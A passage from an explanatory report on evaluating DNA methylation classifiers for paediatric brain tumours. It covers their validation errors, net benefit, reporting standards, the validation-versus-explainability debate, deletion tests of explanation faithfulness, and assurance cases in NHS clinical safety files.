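| Non-tumour lesions scoring above 0.9 for the broad type | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Non-tumour lesions confidently labelled as tumours | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The classifiers agreed with the pathologist on 66 tumours and gave a more precise diagnosis for 41 of them. This could be valuable, since doctors treat some subgroups of medulloblastoma more intensively than others. But a pathologist who sees only "medulloblastoma" on the slide can't use it to confirm the subgroup, so the 88% agreement provides little evidence about whether the added detail was right.

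The other nine results conflicted with the pathologist's diagnosis. Four of them had low scores, including the two tumours labelled as normal tissue. The rest had high scores, but the team re-examined the slides and did more molecular tests, which confirmed the original diagnoses. The paper reports five such cases in one place and four in another, so roughly one brain tumour in 15 to 20 received a wrong label with a high score.

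In one of the conflicts, both classifiers labelled a pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma as a ganglioglioma. They agreed on the broad type in 74 of the 75 tumours, but this case shows why a pathologist shouldn't treat their agreement as proof.

The most worrying errors involved children who had no tumour. The NIH classifier confidently assigned three lesions to low-grade glioma. One was a cavernous angioma (a cluster of abnormal blood vessels), one came from a child with tuberous sclerosis (a genetic condition), and one was a patch of malformed brain tissue. A doctor who relied on the score alone could have ordered unnecessary surgery or cancer treatment. Pathologists prevented this by checking the slides, without any explanation of the scores.

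With only ten lesions, the NIH classifier's true error rate for such tissue could be from 7% to 65%. The Heidelberg classifier made no such error, but its rate could still be as high as 31%, so the comparison doesn't prove that it is safer. The comparison does show that higher scores are not necessarily a good sign, because the NIH classifier gave confident results for more brain tumours without agreeing with pathologists any more often. In a validation study that included only tumours, it would have looked like the better choice, and its false alarms would not have been found.

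Researchers also have to decide what counts as the correct diagnosis. Because the WHO criteria for some brain tumours include methylation, pathologists may see the classifier's result before they make the final diagnosis. The classifier is then partly being tested against its own result. The Doha team mostly avoided this by comparing the classifiers' results with the initial microscope diagnosis, but that diagnosis can be wrong. For 33 tumours, they also had sequencing or chromosome tests, and the classifiers agreed with the combined diagnosis in 28.

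### Whether patients benefit

A correct diagnosis has clinical utility only if it leads to better care. The Heidelberg classifier reassigned some children's high-grade gliomas to lower-grade subclasses. This shows that the classifier could change decisions, but not that the children would live longer or suffer less.

Statisticians can estimate the likely benefit from accuracy data by weighing the cases found against the false alarms. One common measure is net benefit:

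net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of patients

Here w is the harm of treating one patient unnecessarily, relative to the benefit of treating one who needs it. In the example with a prevalence of 1%, the classifier found 95 cases and raised 99 false alarms among 10,000 patients. If w is 0.1, that result is worth the same as finding 85 cases with no false alarms. If w is 1, the net benefit is slightly below zero, and patients would be better off if nobody acted on the result. The classifier is equally accurate in both situations, so accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to use it.

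Net benefit is still a calculation, not direct evidence that a classifier helps patients. To get that evidence, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to diagnosis with or without the classifier and compare their outcomes. Such a trial is difficult when a tumour is rare, and it becomes harder to justify once methylation profiling is part of the official diagnostic criteria.

Such a trial would also measure how pathologists use the classifier, which tests of the classifier alone leave out. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, a biased model made clinicians less accurate than they were without one. A slightly less accurate classifier could therefore lead to better diagnoses if pathologists caught more of its mistakes. They might catch more mistakes with an interpretable model, but the experiments with clinicians so far give little support for this.

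### After the classifier is in use

A laboratory needs to keep checking a classifier after adopting it, because reagents, equipment and patients change. One cheap check is to run a control sample, as the Doha team did. A laboratory could also track how many samples score below the threshold each month, since a sudden rise might indicate a fault. These checks can miss errors that come with high scores. To find those, someone has to compare the classifier's results with later tests and patient outcomes, which can take years.

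New equipment does not always change a classifier's scores significantly. When the Doha team switched to a newer array that measures more sites, the scores did not differ significantly. This was expected, because the classifiers use sites found on both versions.

Changing the tumour classes has greater consequences. Suppose a tumour scores 0.94 for one class. If the developers then split that class in two, the new version might give the subclasses 0.55 and 0.39. Neither score reaches 0.9, although the tumour and the total are unchanged. Each subclass also has fewer test cases than the old class had.

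*DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* describes a study in which researchers ran all 240 of their tumours through a new version of the Heidelberg classifier, which had grown from 91 classes to 184. They kept the old cutoff of 0.84 but acknowledged that the best cutoff for the new version was not yet clear. Rerunning old samples shows which diagnoses change, but further evidence is needed to show whether the new ones are better. A US manufacturer could describe such updates in advance in a change control plan, but would still have to test each one.

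Evidence for one classifier doesn't apply to another. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* reports that classifiers from different institutions differ in their reference tumours, data processing, class names and scoring. According to Al Sharie and colleagues, a confident result from the NIH classifier requires a high score at both the broad and the class level. A laboratory that applied the Heidelberg rules to an NIH result could therefore report a class that the evidence does not support.

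### What the reporting standards ask about explanation

Journals and reviewers use three recent standards to judge studies of medical AI. TRIPOD+AI covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, PROBAST+AI helps readers judge how well researchers built and tested such models, and STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. More than 240 people took part in developing STARD-AI, according to *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025). *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* lists its items.

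None of the three has an item about explaining a model's results.

| Standard | Length | Some of what it covers | Closest it comes to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 27 items | Calibration, performance in subgroups, how researchers chose the cutoffs | Details of the full model, including any limits on access |
| STARD-AI | 40 items | Unclear results, how outside patients differ from the training group | Any analysis of errors, and whether outputs are open to audit |
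| PROBAST+AI | 34 questions | Representative patients, sample size, leaks between training and test data | Whether the inputs are available when doctors would use the model |

These standards would have highlighted several of the problems above. Under STARD-AI, researchers should say whether they chose a cutoff in advance or after exploring the data, which is the problem with the lung cancer network's cutoff of 0.29. PROBAST+AI includes a question about whether the people who determined the correct diagnosis knew the model's inputs.

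The standards support transparency much more than explanation. Collins and colleagues note that machine learning models often can't be reduced to a simple equation and that even the inputs sometimes remain unclear. They propose that researchers share the formula, the code or a way to run the model, so that others can test it. The developer of an opaque random forest can do this just as well as the developer of a scoring table.

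A study can therefore meet TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and PROBAST+AI without explaining any of its results. Explanations may still be useful, because TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI set only minimum requirements for reporting, and Moons and colleagues say that users of PROBAST+AI can always assess more. But developers can't cite these three to support a claim that scientific standards require an explainable classifier.

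### The case that validation is enough

The philosopher Alex John London makes the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still use lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it works. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a good explanation can be a poor guide to what helps patients. London concludes that showing that a method works can matter more than explaining how.

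The history of cancer signatures supports him. Duke's cisplatin signature had a convincing biological explanation but was worthless. Many breast cancer signatures predict survival even though their biological explanations are probably wrong.

The comparison with drugs, however, sets a high standard. Regulators now expect trials in which patients who take a new drug do better than those who don't. Most of the evidence for genomic classifiers concerns agreement with a diagnosis, not whether patients do better. Unlike a drug, which remains the same molecule, a classifier can also gain 93 classes between versions. London's argument therefore justifies relying on an opaque classifier only to the extent that its developers have tested the version in use as thoroughly as a drug.

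Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain a single patient's result, because a person still has to guess what the explanation means and may guess in the model's favour. They recommended thorough validation instead, though they accepted that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

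The experiments with clinicians and the tests of feature attribution support their view of single results. Neither TRIPOD+AI nor PROBAST+AI has an item on explanation. This is not fully independent support for their view, because all three helped write both standards, although surveys of well over a hundred people also shaped them.

In the same year, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma asked in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* what would justify a doctor in believing an opaque model. They answered that the model must be a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. Doctors can judge this from how developers tested the model, how well it performs when conditions change, its record in use and what experts know about the subject. People accept many beliefs on this basis, as when they trust a thermometer with a good record without knowing how it works.

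But Durán and Jongsma thought that even when reliability justifies believing a result, a doctor still has to consider whether acting on it is right for the patient.

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their own verdicts with the systems'. When the system is a black box, they argue, this duty conflicts with the ideal of doctors and patients deciding together, because neither can discuss the reasons for the verdict.

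### Rare tumours, unusual patients and the doctor's duty

Critics can reply that many tumour types lack the validation that London and the others rely on. The reference set for crossNN, for example, contained 21 tumours with changes in the gene *MN1*, too few to establish how often a score of 0.95 for that type is right.

An explanation may not fill the gap. A faithful one could show which CpG sites produced the score, but the classifier may have learned features that the 21 tumours share by chance. İlgen and colleagues write that explanations can't compensate for unreliable evidence, poor calibration or too little validation. A pathologist would learn more by testing the tumour for a change in *MN1*, and the name of the class is enough to suggest that test. Classes defined only by a cluster in the methylation data may have no such test, but an explanation would be just as hard to check.

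A second reply concerns patients who differ from those in the validation study. Suppose a classifier is right for 97% of 2,000 patients, and 100 of them belong to an ethnic group that was rare in the training data. If half of the 60 errors fall in that group, the classifier is right for only 70% of its members and 98% of everyone else, even though the overall figure looks excellent. Researchers can find such a gap by reporting results for each group, as TRIPOD+AI recommends, but they can't do so for every combination of age, ancestry, previous treatment and tissue quality.

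Information about the individual case is more useful here. The Doha team looked at where unusual tumours fell on plots of reference samples. A giant cell glioblastoma fell among samples of inflamed normal tissue on one plot, which suggested that the sample was impure or contaminated. The misclassified pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma fell among the gangliogliomas on the NIH plot, in agreement with the wrong label, but between two groups on the team's own plot. A pathologist can use such plots to spot patients to whom the validation results may not apply, without knowing how the classifier reached its score, but the plots can also be falsely reassuring.

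The last reply is that doctors have a duty to justify their decisions. London quotes earlier researchers on expert systems, who demanded that a system or the expert using it show why its actions are "reasonable in terms of principles of the domain". For a tumour, this would mean connecting the diagnosis to what is known about the disease. A validation study can't do that, because it measures only how often the classifier was right about other patients.

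This is the most persuasive of the three replies when the classifier's score conflicts with the slide. The pathologist then has to decide whether this patient is one of the exceptions, which an average error rate can't show. But the pathologist's duty is to justify the diagnosis, and that doesn't always require justifying every step in the computation. A pathologist could write that the tumour scored 0.96 on a named version of the classifier, that the sample contained plenty of tumour cells, and that sequencing found the mutation expected for that type. Another doctor could check each statement without knowing which CpG sites the classifier used.

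## What standard would an explanation have to meet to count as evidence?

Laboratories have agreed methods for showing that a test is accurate, but no regulator or standards body appears to have set a minimum standard for explanations. A developer who wants to use an explanation as evidence therefore has to state exactly what it is meant to prove and choose checks that the explanation could fail.

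Innani and colleagues write that neither the FDA nor Europe's CE marking system specifies how much evidence about an explanation is enough, so developers don't know what to provide and reviewers don't know what to require. The UK's device regulations don't address explainability, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The agency adds that two technical standards, ISO/IEC 22989 and BS/AAMI 34971, mention transparency but don't specify what regulators, clinicians or patients should each expect from an explanation.

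The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which covers AI-based diagnostics, recommends that manufacturers work closely with clinical users to design explanations. It does not set a minimum score for explanations.

PANProfiler Colorectal, one product in that programme, predicts from ordinary tissue images whether a bowel cancer has a particular DNA repair fault that can affect treatment. To explain its results, it came with measurements of the make-up of the tissue and the tumour. A pathologist can check these against the slide more easily than a coloured heatmap. But even if the measurements are right, the model may not have relied on them.

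### Seven recommendations for genomic models

The most detailed proposal for genomics comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose audit found that explanation methods often disagree. They sort seven recommendations by effort and would require any study that reports explanations to follow the low-effort ones.

| Effort | Recommendation | What researchers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Use several methods | Apply at least three from different families and report how far they agree |
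| Low | Include negative controls | Compare the explanation with random importance scores or scrambled DNA |
| Low | Measure instead of judging by eye | Fix the measure before looking at any explanation |
| Low | Report all the cases | Give the spread of results and say how they chose any examples |
| Moderate | Test faithfulness | Mask the top inputs, then keep only those, and compare with random masking |
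| Moderate | Vary the conditions | Include uncertain predictions and different kinds of DNA region |
| High | Run laboratory experiments with controls | Sample targets from the whole range of scores, register them in advance and publish the failures |

Most of this would suit a methylation classifier with small changes. A laboratory could shuffle the tumour labels, retrain the model and see whether the explanations look just as convincing. This would replace scrambling the order of DNA letters, which makes no sense for a list of beta values. The laboratory could vary the conditions by including tumours that score 0.6 as well as 0.95, samples with few tumour cells, and more than one version of the array.

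The advice on sampling matters because many genes may affect a tumour. Suppose a laboratory disables the ten genes that an explanation ranks highest, and eight of them affect the growth of cancer cells. Eight of the ten lowest-ranked genes might have done the same, and the laboratory can't tell unless it tests some of those too.

Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree or barely outperform random scores. Innani and colleagues tolerate more disagreement. They recommend using at least one method based on a model's gradients and one that alters its inputs. They treat a conflict between the two as a possible sign of ambiguous reasoning that a pathologist should review.

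Their advice is better where methods disagree, because two methods can measure different things and both be right. For example, when two genes can replace each other, SHAP gives both credit, but deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction. The rule to stop is sound when an explanation does no better than random scores, because a difference in what the methods measure doesn't excuse that failure.

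None of the seven recommendations sets a score that an explanation must reach. A developer has to decide how much agreement is enough, and could choose a figure that the explanation is sure to reach. It would be safer to publish the pass mark before running the test and to have someone outside the company agree to it.

### A deletion test, and how it can mislead

An explanation must first be faithful to the model, because one that misdescribes the model is not evidence about it, however sensible it sounds. Suppose a classifier gives a tumour a score of 0.95, and an explanation ranks the CpG sites by importance. To check the ranking, a tester masks some of the sites so that the classifier cannot use them, then runs it again.

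| Sites masked | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| The 20 top-ranked sites | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 20 random sites | 0.93 | 0.02 |

This supports the explanation, because masking the named sites lowered the score far more than masking the same number of other sites. The 0.40 alone would be weaker evidence, since masking any 20 sites might disrupt the classifier. One random set could also be unusual, so the tester should draw many. If none of 1,000 random sets lowers the score by as much as 0.55, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 300 random sets would do so.

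The random sites should vary among tumours about as much as the named sites. Otherwise the comparison is too easy, because a site with the same methylation in every tumour can't help to tell tumours apart.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend the reverse test, keeping only the 20 top-ranked sites and masking the rest. If the score stays near 0.95, those sites are enough to produce the result. If it falls to 0.50, the classifier also needed other sites, and a report should not say that the diagnosis "rests on" the 20.

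The deletion test can also fail a true explanation. A model trained on masked data, as crossNN was, should spread its evidence over many sites that carry the same information. Suppose such a classifier is choosing between two diagnoses. All its evidence for the diagnosis it chooses comes from 1,000 sites, in 20 groups of 50 neighbours, and each site adds the same small amount to a weighted sum. The explanation lists one site from each group.

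| Sites masked | Evidence removed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.950 |
| The 20 named sites | 2% | 0.947 |
| All 1,000 sites in those 20 groups | 100% | 0.500 |
| 1,000 sites in 20 other groups | 0% | 0.950 |

The sum behind a score of 0.95 is 2.94, because 1 / (1 + e^−2.94) = 0.95. Masking the 20 listed sites, out of 1,000, lowers the sum by 2%, to about 2.89. The score barely changes, even though every listed site contributed to it, so a tester who masked only those sites would wrongly reject the explanation. Masking each whole group of sites shows how much the classifier relied on the information that the sites in the group share.

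The small drop does disprove the stronger claim that the diagnosis depends on these 20 sites in particular. The tester therefore needs to know the exact sentence that will appear in the report, because "the result reflects methylation in these 20 regions" would pass and "the result depends on these 20 sites" would fail.

The result can depend on how the tester groups the sites. Sites may be correlated because they are neighbours, or only because they all differ between the same tumour types. If the tester groups sites by their correlation across all the reference tumours, nearly every site that separates two types may end up in one very large group. Masking that group would ruin the score no matter which of its sites the explanation had named. It is safer to group sites by their correlation within each tumour type or by their position on the chromosome, and to fix the groups before seeing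 the explanation.

The mask itself can also cause problems. In crossNN, a masked site has the value 0, which appeared constantly in training. An ordinary random forest has no value for "missing", so the tester has to supply one, and a beta value of 0 would mean "unmethylated", which may point towards some tumour types. Innani and colleagues warn of a similar problem in tissue images, where a blacked-out patch doesn't look like real tissue. They suggest blurring the patch or filling it in from the surrounding tissue. For methylation, the tester could replace the values for a whole group of sites with those from another patient's tumour, so that the new values at least occur together in a real sample, and repeat this with many donors.

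Innani and colleagues also recommend RemOve And Retrain, a method in which researchers delete the top-ranked inputs and train a new model on the remaining data. A new methylation classifier would probably do just as well using other sites. Researchers would then know that the deleted sites were replaceable, but not whether the original classifier had relied on them.

### Stability, biology, uncertainty and benefit

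The stability an explanation needs depends on the claim. If the claim is about one classifier, a laboratory can run the same tumour's DNA several times, as the Doha team did with a medulloblastoma, and check that the same groups of sites appear in the explanation each time. Innani and colleagues also propose testing whether explanations remain stable across institutions, which they say researchers rarely do.

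If the claim is about the disease, the explanation should also hold up when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining can reverse the order of individual inputs, so the laboratory would do better to rank groups of inputs. It should then repeat the retraining and ranking with shuffled labels, because a model's design alone can make an explanation stable, as happened with P-NET.

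Agreement with known biology is the easiest property to achieve by accident. Innani and colleagues use the term "causability" for how well an explanation helps a pathologist understand causes in a clinically meaningful way. They would judge it by whether experts agree with the explanation and whether it matches established diagnostic criteria. Participants at the MHRA's 2025 workshop also saw value in comparing explanations with what clinicians find plausible. The Duke group's cisplatin signature would have done well on such a test, because its gene list included the DNA repair genes that experts expected to see.

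A better test uses the explanation to predict something that nobody has measured yet. Maas and colleagues did something similar when they stained tumours for macrophages after a list of sites pointed to them. A laboratory could go further by writing down in advance which tumours should contain the most macrophages, and by including some low-ranked sites that it expects to show no link. If those sites showed the link too, the explanation would have added little.

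An explanation should also include a measure of its uncertainty. The drop in the deletion test might range from 0.48 to 0.61 depending on the donor tumours, and the laboratory could report that range instead of a single figure. It can test such ranges with new donors. If it reports them as 95% ranges, about 95 of every 100 new drops should fall inside them.

Some tumours call for a warning more than a list of reasons. Innani and colleagues separate three situations in which a result is doubtful and suggest a way to detect each:

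- A small change in the input would flip the result. Software can search for the smallest change that does so.
- The most similar training cases have conflicting diagnoses. Software can retrieve those cases and show their labels.
- No training case is similar. Software can measure the distance to the nearest ones.

In the last situation, the diagnosis is wrong because the tumour belongs to a type that was not in the classifier's training data, but an explanation might still describe the computation perfectly.

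The remaining property is benefit to the user, which only an experiment with users can establish. A trial that compared genuine explanations with shuffled ones would also need a group of pathologists who saw the results without explanations. Researchers would count the wrong results each group caught and the correct results it overruled.

Such a trial needs many errors. Suppose pathologists catch 50% of wrong results unaided and 70% with a good explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 90 wrong results in each group, and more if the same few pathologists judged them all. A classifier that errs once in 20 tumours would produce 90 errors in about 1,800 cases, so the researchers would have to select or create errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did with their biased model.

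They should also repeat the measurement after some months of use, because an explanation that helps at first might later go unread. The MHRA found that people may check a system's results less closely as they become familiar with it and it proves consistently accurate. In the agency's pilot, monitoring at two hospital sites revealed over-reliance on an AI device at one of them, and the MHRA lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience among the causes.

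### Defending a result and disputing it

Innani and colleagues propose two further criteria that concern the people who use a model. A model is justifiable if a hospital can reasonably defend using it. A reviewer would judge this by the evidence on validation, calibration, fairness between groups of patients and agreement with the standard of care. A model is contestable if pathologists and patients can inspect, challenge and override its results. A reviewer would check that they have a usable way to record a different diagnosis, and that doing so leads to a review.

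A methylation classifier could meet both criteria without explaining its results. A hospital could defend it with validation data, and a pathologist could dispute a score by sequencing a gene or re-examining the slide. An explanation makes a result easier to contest only if it includes a claim that a pathologist can test, such as a resemblance to *BRAF*-mutant cases.

Innani and colleagues also want regulators to match the evidence to the risk. A visual explanation might be enough for software that screens slides before a pathologist reads them. Moderate-risk software would need numerical attributions and a measure of faithfulness, and high-risk software would need several methods and tests at more than one site. A tumour classifier would presumably count as high-risk, because its result can determine treatment.

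### Explanations within an assurance case

An explanation could pass all these tests and the classifier could still be unsafe. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power deal with the wider question by writing an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When its subject is safety, people often call it a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual building blocks, which are claims, arguments and evidence. Applied to an invented classifier, they might look like this:

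- **Claim:** The classifier does not rely on differences between array scanners.
- **Evidence:** Masking the sites that differ most between scanners changed the score by less than 0.02 in 195 of 200 tumours.
- **Argument:** If the classifier relied on those differences, masking the sites that carry them would have changed its scores more often.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Writing the argument down makes it easier to challenge. A critic might accept the measurements but object that the laboratory compared only two scanners, or that it missed some of the affected sites.

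Lee and colleagues stress that developers must keep such a case up to date, because AI systems change after release. The 195 tumours are evidence about one version of the classifier, so after retraining it the laboratory would have to run the test again or withdraw the claim.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument that a model is interpretable enough for its purpose, to be used as part of a larger assurance case. A developer who follows it has to justify the method and format of the explanation and show that they suit the setting, the audience and the time of use. For a methylation classifier, the developer might argue that deletion tests on groups of sites are the right method, that one sentence naming a confirmatory test is the right format, and that the pathologist needs the explanation before signing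 the report.

Explanations can serve very different purposes. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must be able to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, with one that cannot allow an accident and so needs to predict how the model will behave. A laboratory may need to do both. To investigate a wrong diagnosis, it would need the saved data, the exact software version and an explanation of that result. Preventing another would require knowing which kinds of sample the classifier tends to get wrong.

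*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) places explanation methods within a safety argument for medical AI and concludes that they are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". There seems to be no published example of a laboratory using Ward and Habli's pattern for a genomic classifier, so it is unclear whether it would lead to better decisions than an ordinary validation report.

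### Putting explanations into NHS safety files

Suppliers to the NHS in England already have to produce something similar. Standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to assess clinical risk, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that adopt the software. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as a legal requirement. The standards cover clinical decision support systems, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, so they would probably apply to a methylation classifier in routine use.

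A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and maintain safety documents. These include a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and the controls for it, and a clinical safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that the remaining risks are acceptable.

In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) points out that the NHS clinical safety standards were written for predictable software and don't define how to document an AI model's reasoning. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to the existing files at five stages. Developers would use explanations of the whole model to look for hazards and explanations of single cases to check the model's reasoning. They would then test whether clinicians understand the explanations, summarise the findings in the safety case and, after release, watch for changes in what the model relies on.

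Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP suggests that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers record this as a hazard, add data and retrain. After that, the SHAP results look more balanced, and LIME explanations of predictions for single patients fit what doctors would expect.

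The example shows how an explanation could prompt a useful repair, but the people in it mostly check whether the repair is plausible. Nobody masks the lactate values to see whether the retrained model uses them, or counts missed patients to see whether there are fewer. A clinical safety officer should ask for both checks before closing the hazard.

Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", and proposes reporting how stable they are and combining them with tests of performance and bias. The proposal sets no minimum level of stability, and nobody had tried it in a live NHS setting when it appeared.

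NHS England is now reviewing both standards. According to a notice from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the review should reflect advances including AI, and the consultation closed on September 11, 2026. Hospitals may not have to wait for new standards. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out risk controls. A hospital could use its contract to require that any reason a supplier's software prints in a report be tested for faithfulness.

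### A sketch for a brain tumour classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to adopt a fictional methylation classifier. The main claim is that version 3 of the classifier is acceptably safe for helping neuropathologists diagnose brain tumours, provided that they review the slide and can order further tests. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What an explanation can add |
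|---|---|---|
| The laboratory measures methylation repeatably | Control samples and repeat runs | Nothing |
| Scores above 0.9 are right often enough | Tests of the locked version on outside patients | Nothing |
| Results do not depend on the scanner | Tests on several scanners | Some support, or a refutation |
| Samples with few tumour cells rarely cause confident errors | Tumour DNA mixed with normal DNA in known amounts | A possible reason for the errors that do occur |
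| Any reason printed in a report is true | Deletion tests on groups of sites in many tumours | Nothing, because the explanation is what the hospital is testing |
| Pathologists catch enough of the wrong results | A trial that includes known errors | Support, if it helped pathologists in the trial |

An explanation can refute the claim about scanners more easily than it can confirm it. If masking the scanner-sensitive sites lowers many scores from 0.95 to 0.60, and masking random groups of the same size does not, that is strong evidence against the claim. If the scores stay at 0.95, the classifier may still depend on the age of the tissue block or on how the laboratory preserved it, because the test did not mask the sites those factors affect.

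A hospital's main claim, that its model is accurate, depends entirely on validation. Almufareh and colleagues' lung cancer network failed on European patients even though its explanation was sensible. A hospital could make the accuracy claim without explanations, but it would need tests on outside patients.

Printing a reason in the report also creates a hazard, because a false reason could persuade a pathologist to accept a wrong result. The hospital would have to record this in the hazard log and control it. One option is for the software to run the deletion test on every tumour before printing a reason, and to leave the reason out if the named groups of sites affect the score no more than random groups do. The pathologist would still receive the score.

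### Different standards for different users

A developer needs an explanation to be faithful, but it doesn't have to be plausible. Developers can tolerate false alarms because checking an odd input usually takes only a few hours, while failing to notice that a model relies on a shortcut could harm patients. They can therefore investigate an explanation that would be far too uncertain to print in a patient's report.

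A doctor needs an explanation that is faithful for the patient being treated, from a method that has helped other doctors catch mistakes. A method that is right for 95% of patients may still fail for an unusual one, so an average across all tumours is not enough. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants considered it essential for clinicians to have enough information to question a result, recognise uncertainty and override the system. They also thought that a long list of performance measures could be unhelpful.

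A regulator should look at the whole distribution of test results, including the failures, and check that the manufacturer set the pass mark before testing. The MHRA suggests that regulators may need an account of the model as a whole, including which features it uses, what its limits are and how the manufacturer monitors it. The manufacturer should repeat the tests for each new version. Stability matters more to a regulator than to a developer, because the description a regulator approves needs to stay true after the next update. A regulator could also leave explanations out of the decision if the manufacturer makes no claim about them.

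Patients may mainly need to know whether the laboratory used AI, what part it played and what safeguards exist. Participants at the MHRA's workshop disagreed about how much they would want to be told about the use of AI in their own care, and the discussion highlighted the need to ask patients what they want to know. One patient representative said that waiting for results is among the most stressful parts of having cancer, so an explanation that delays the diagnosis would prolong that stress. A plain-language explanation can leave out most of the detail, but it must still be true of the model. A hospital can test whether the explanation is clear by asking patients to say in their own words what tumour they have, how sure the doctors are and what happens next.
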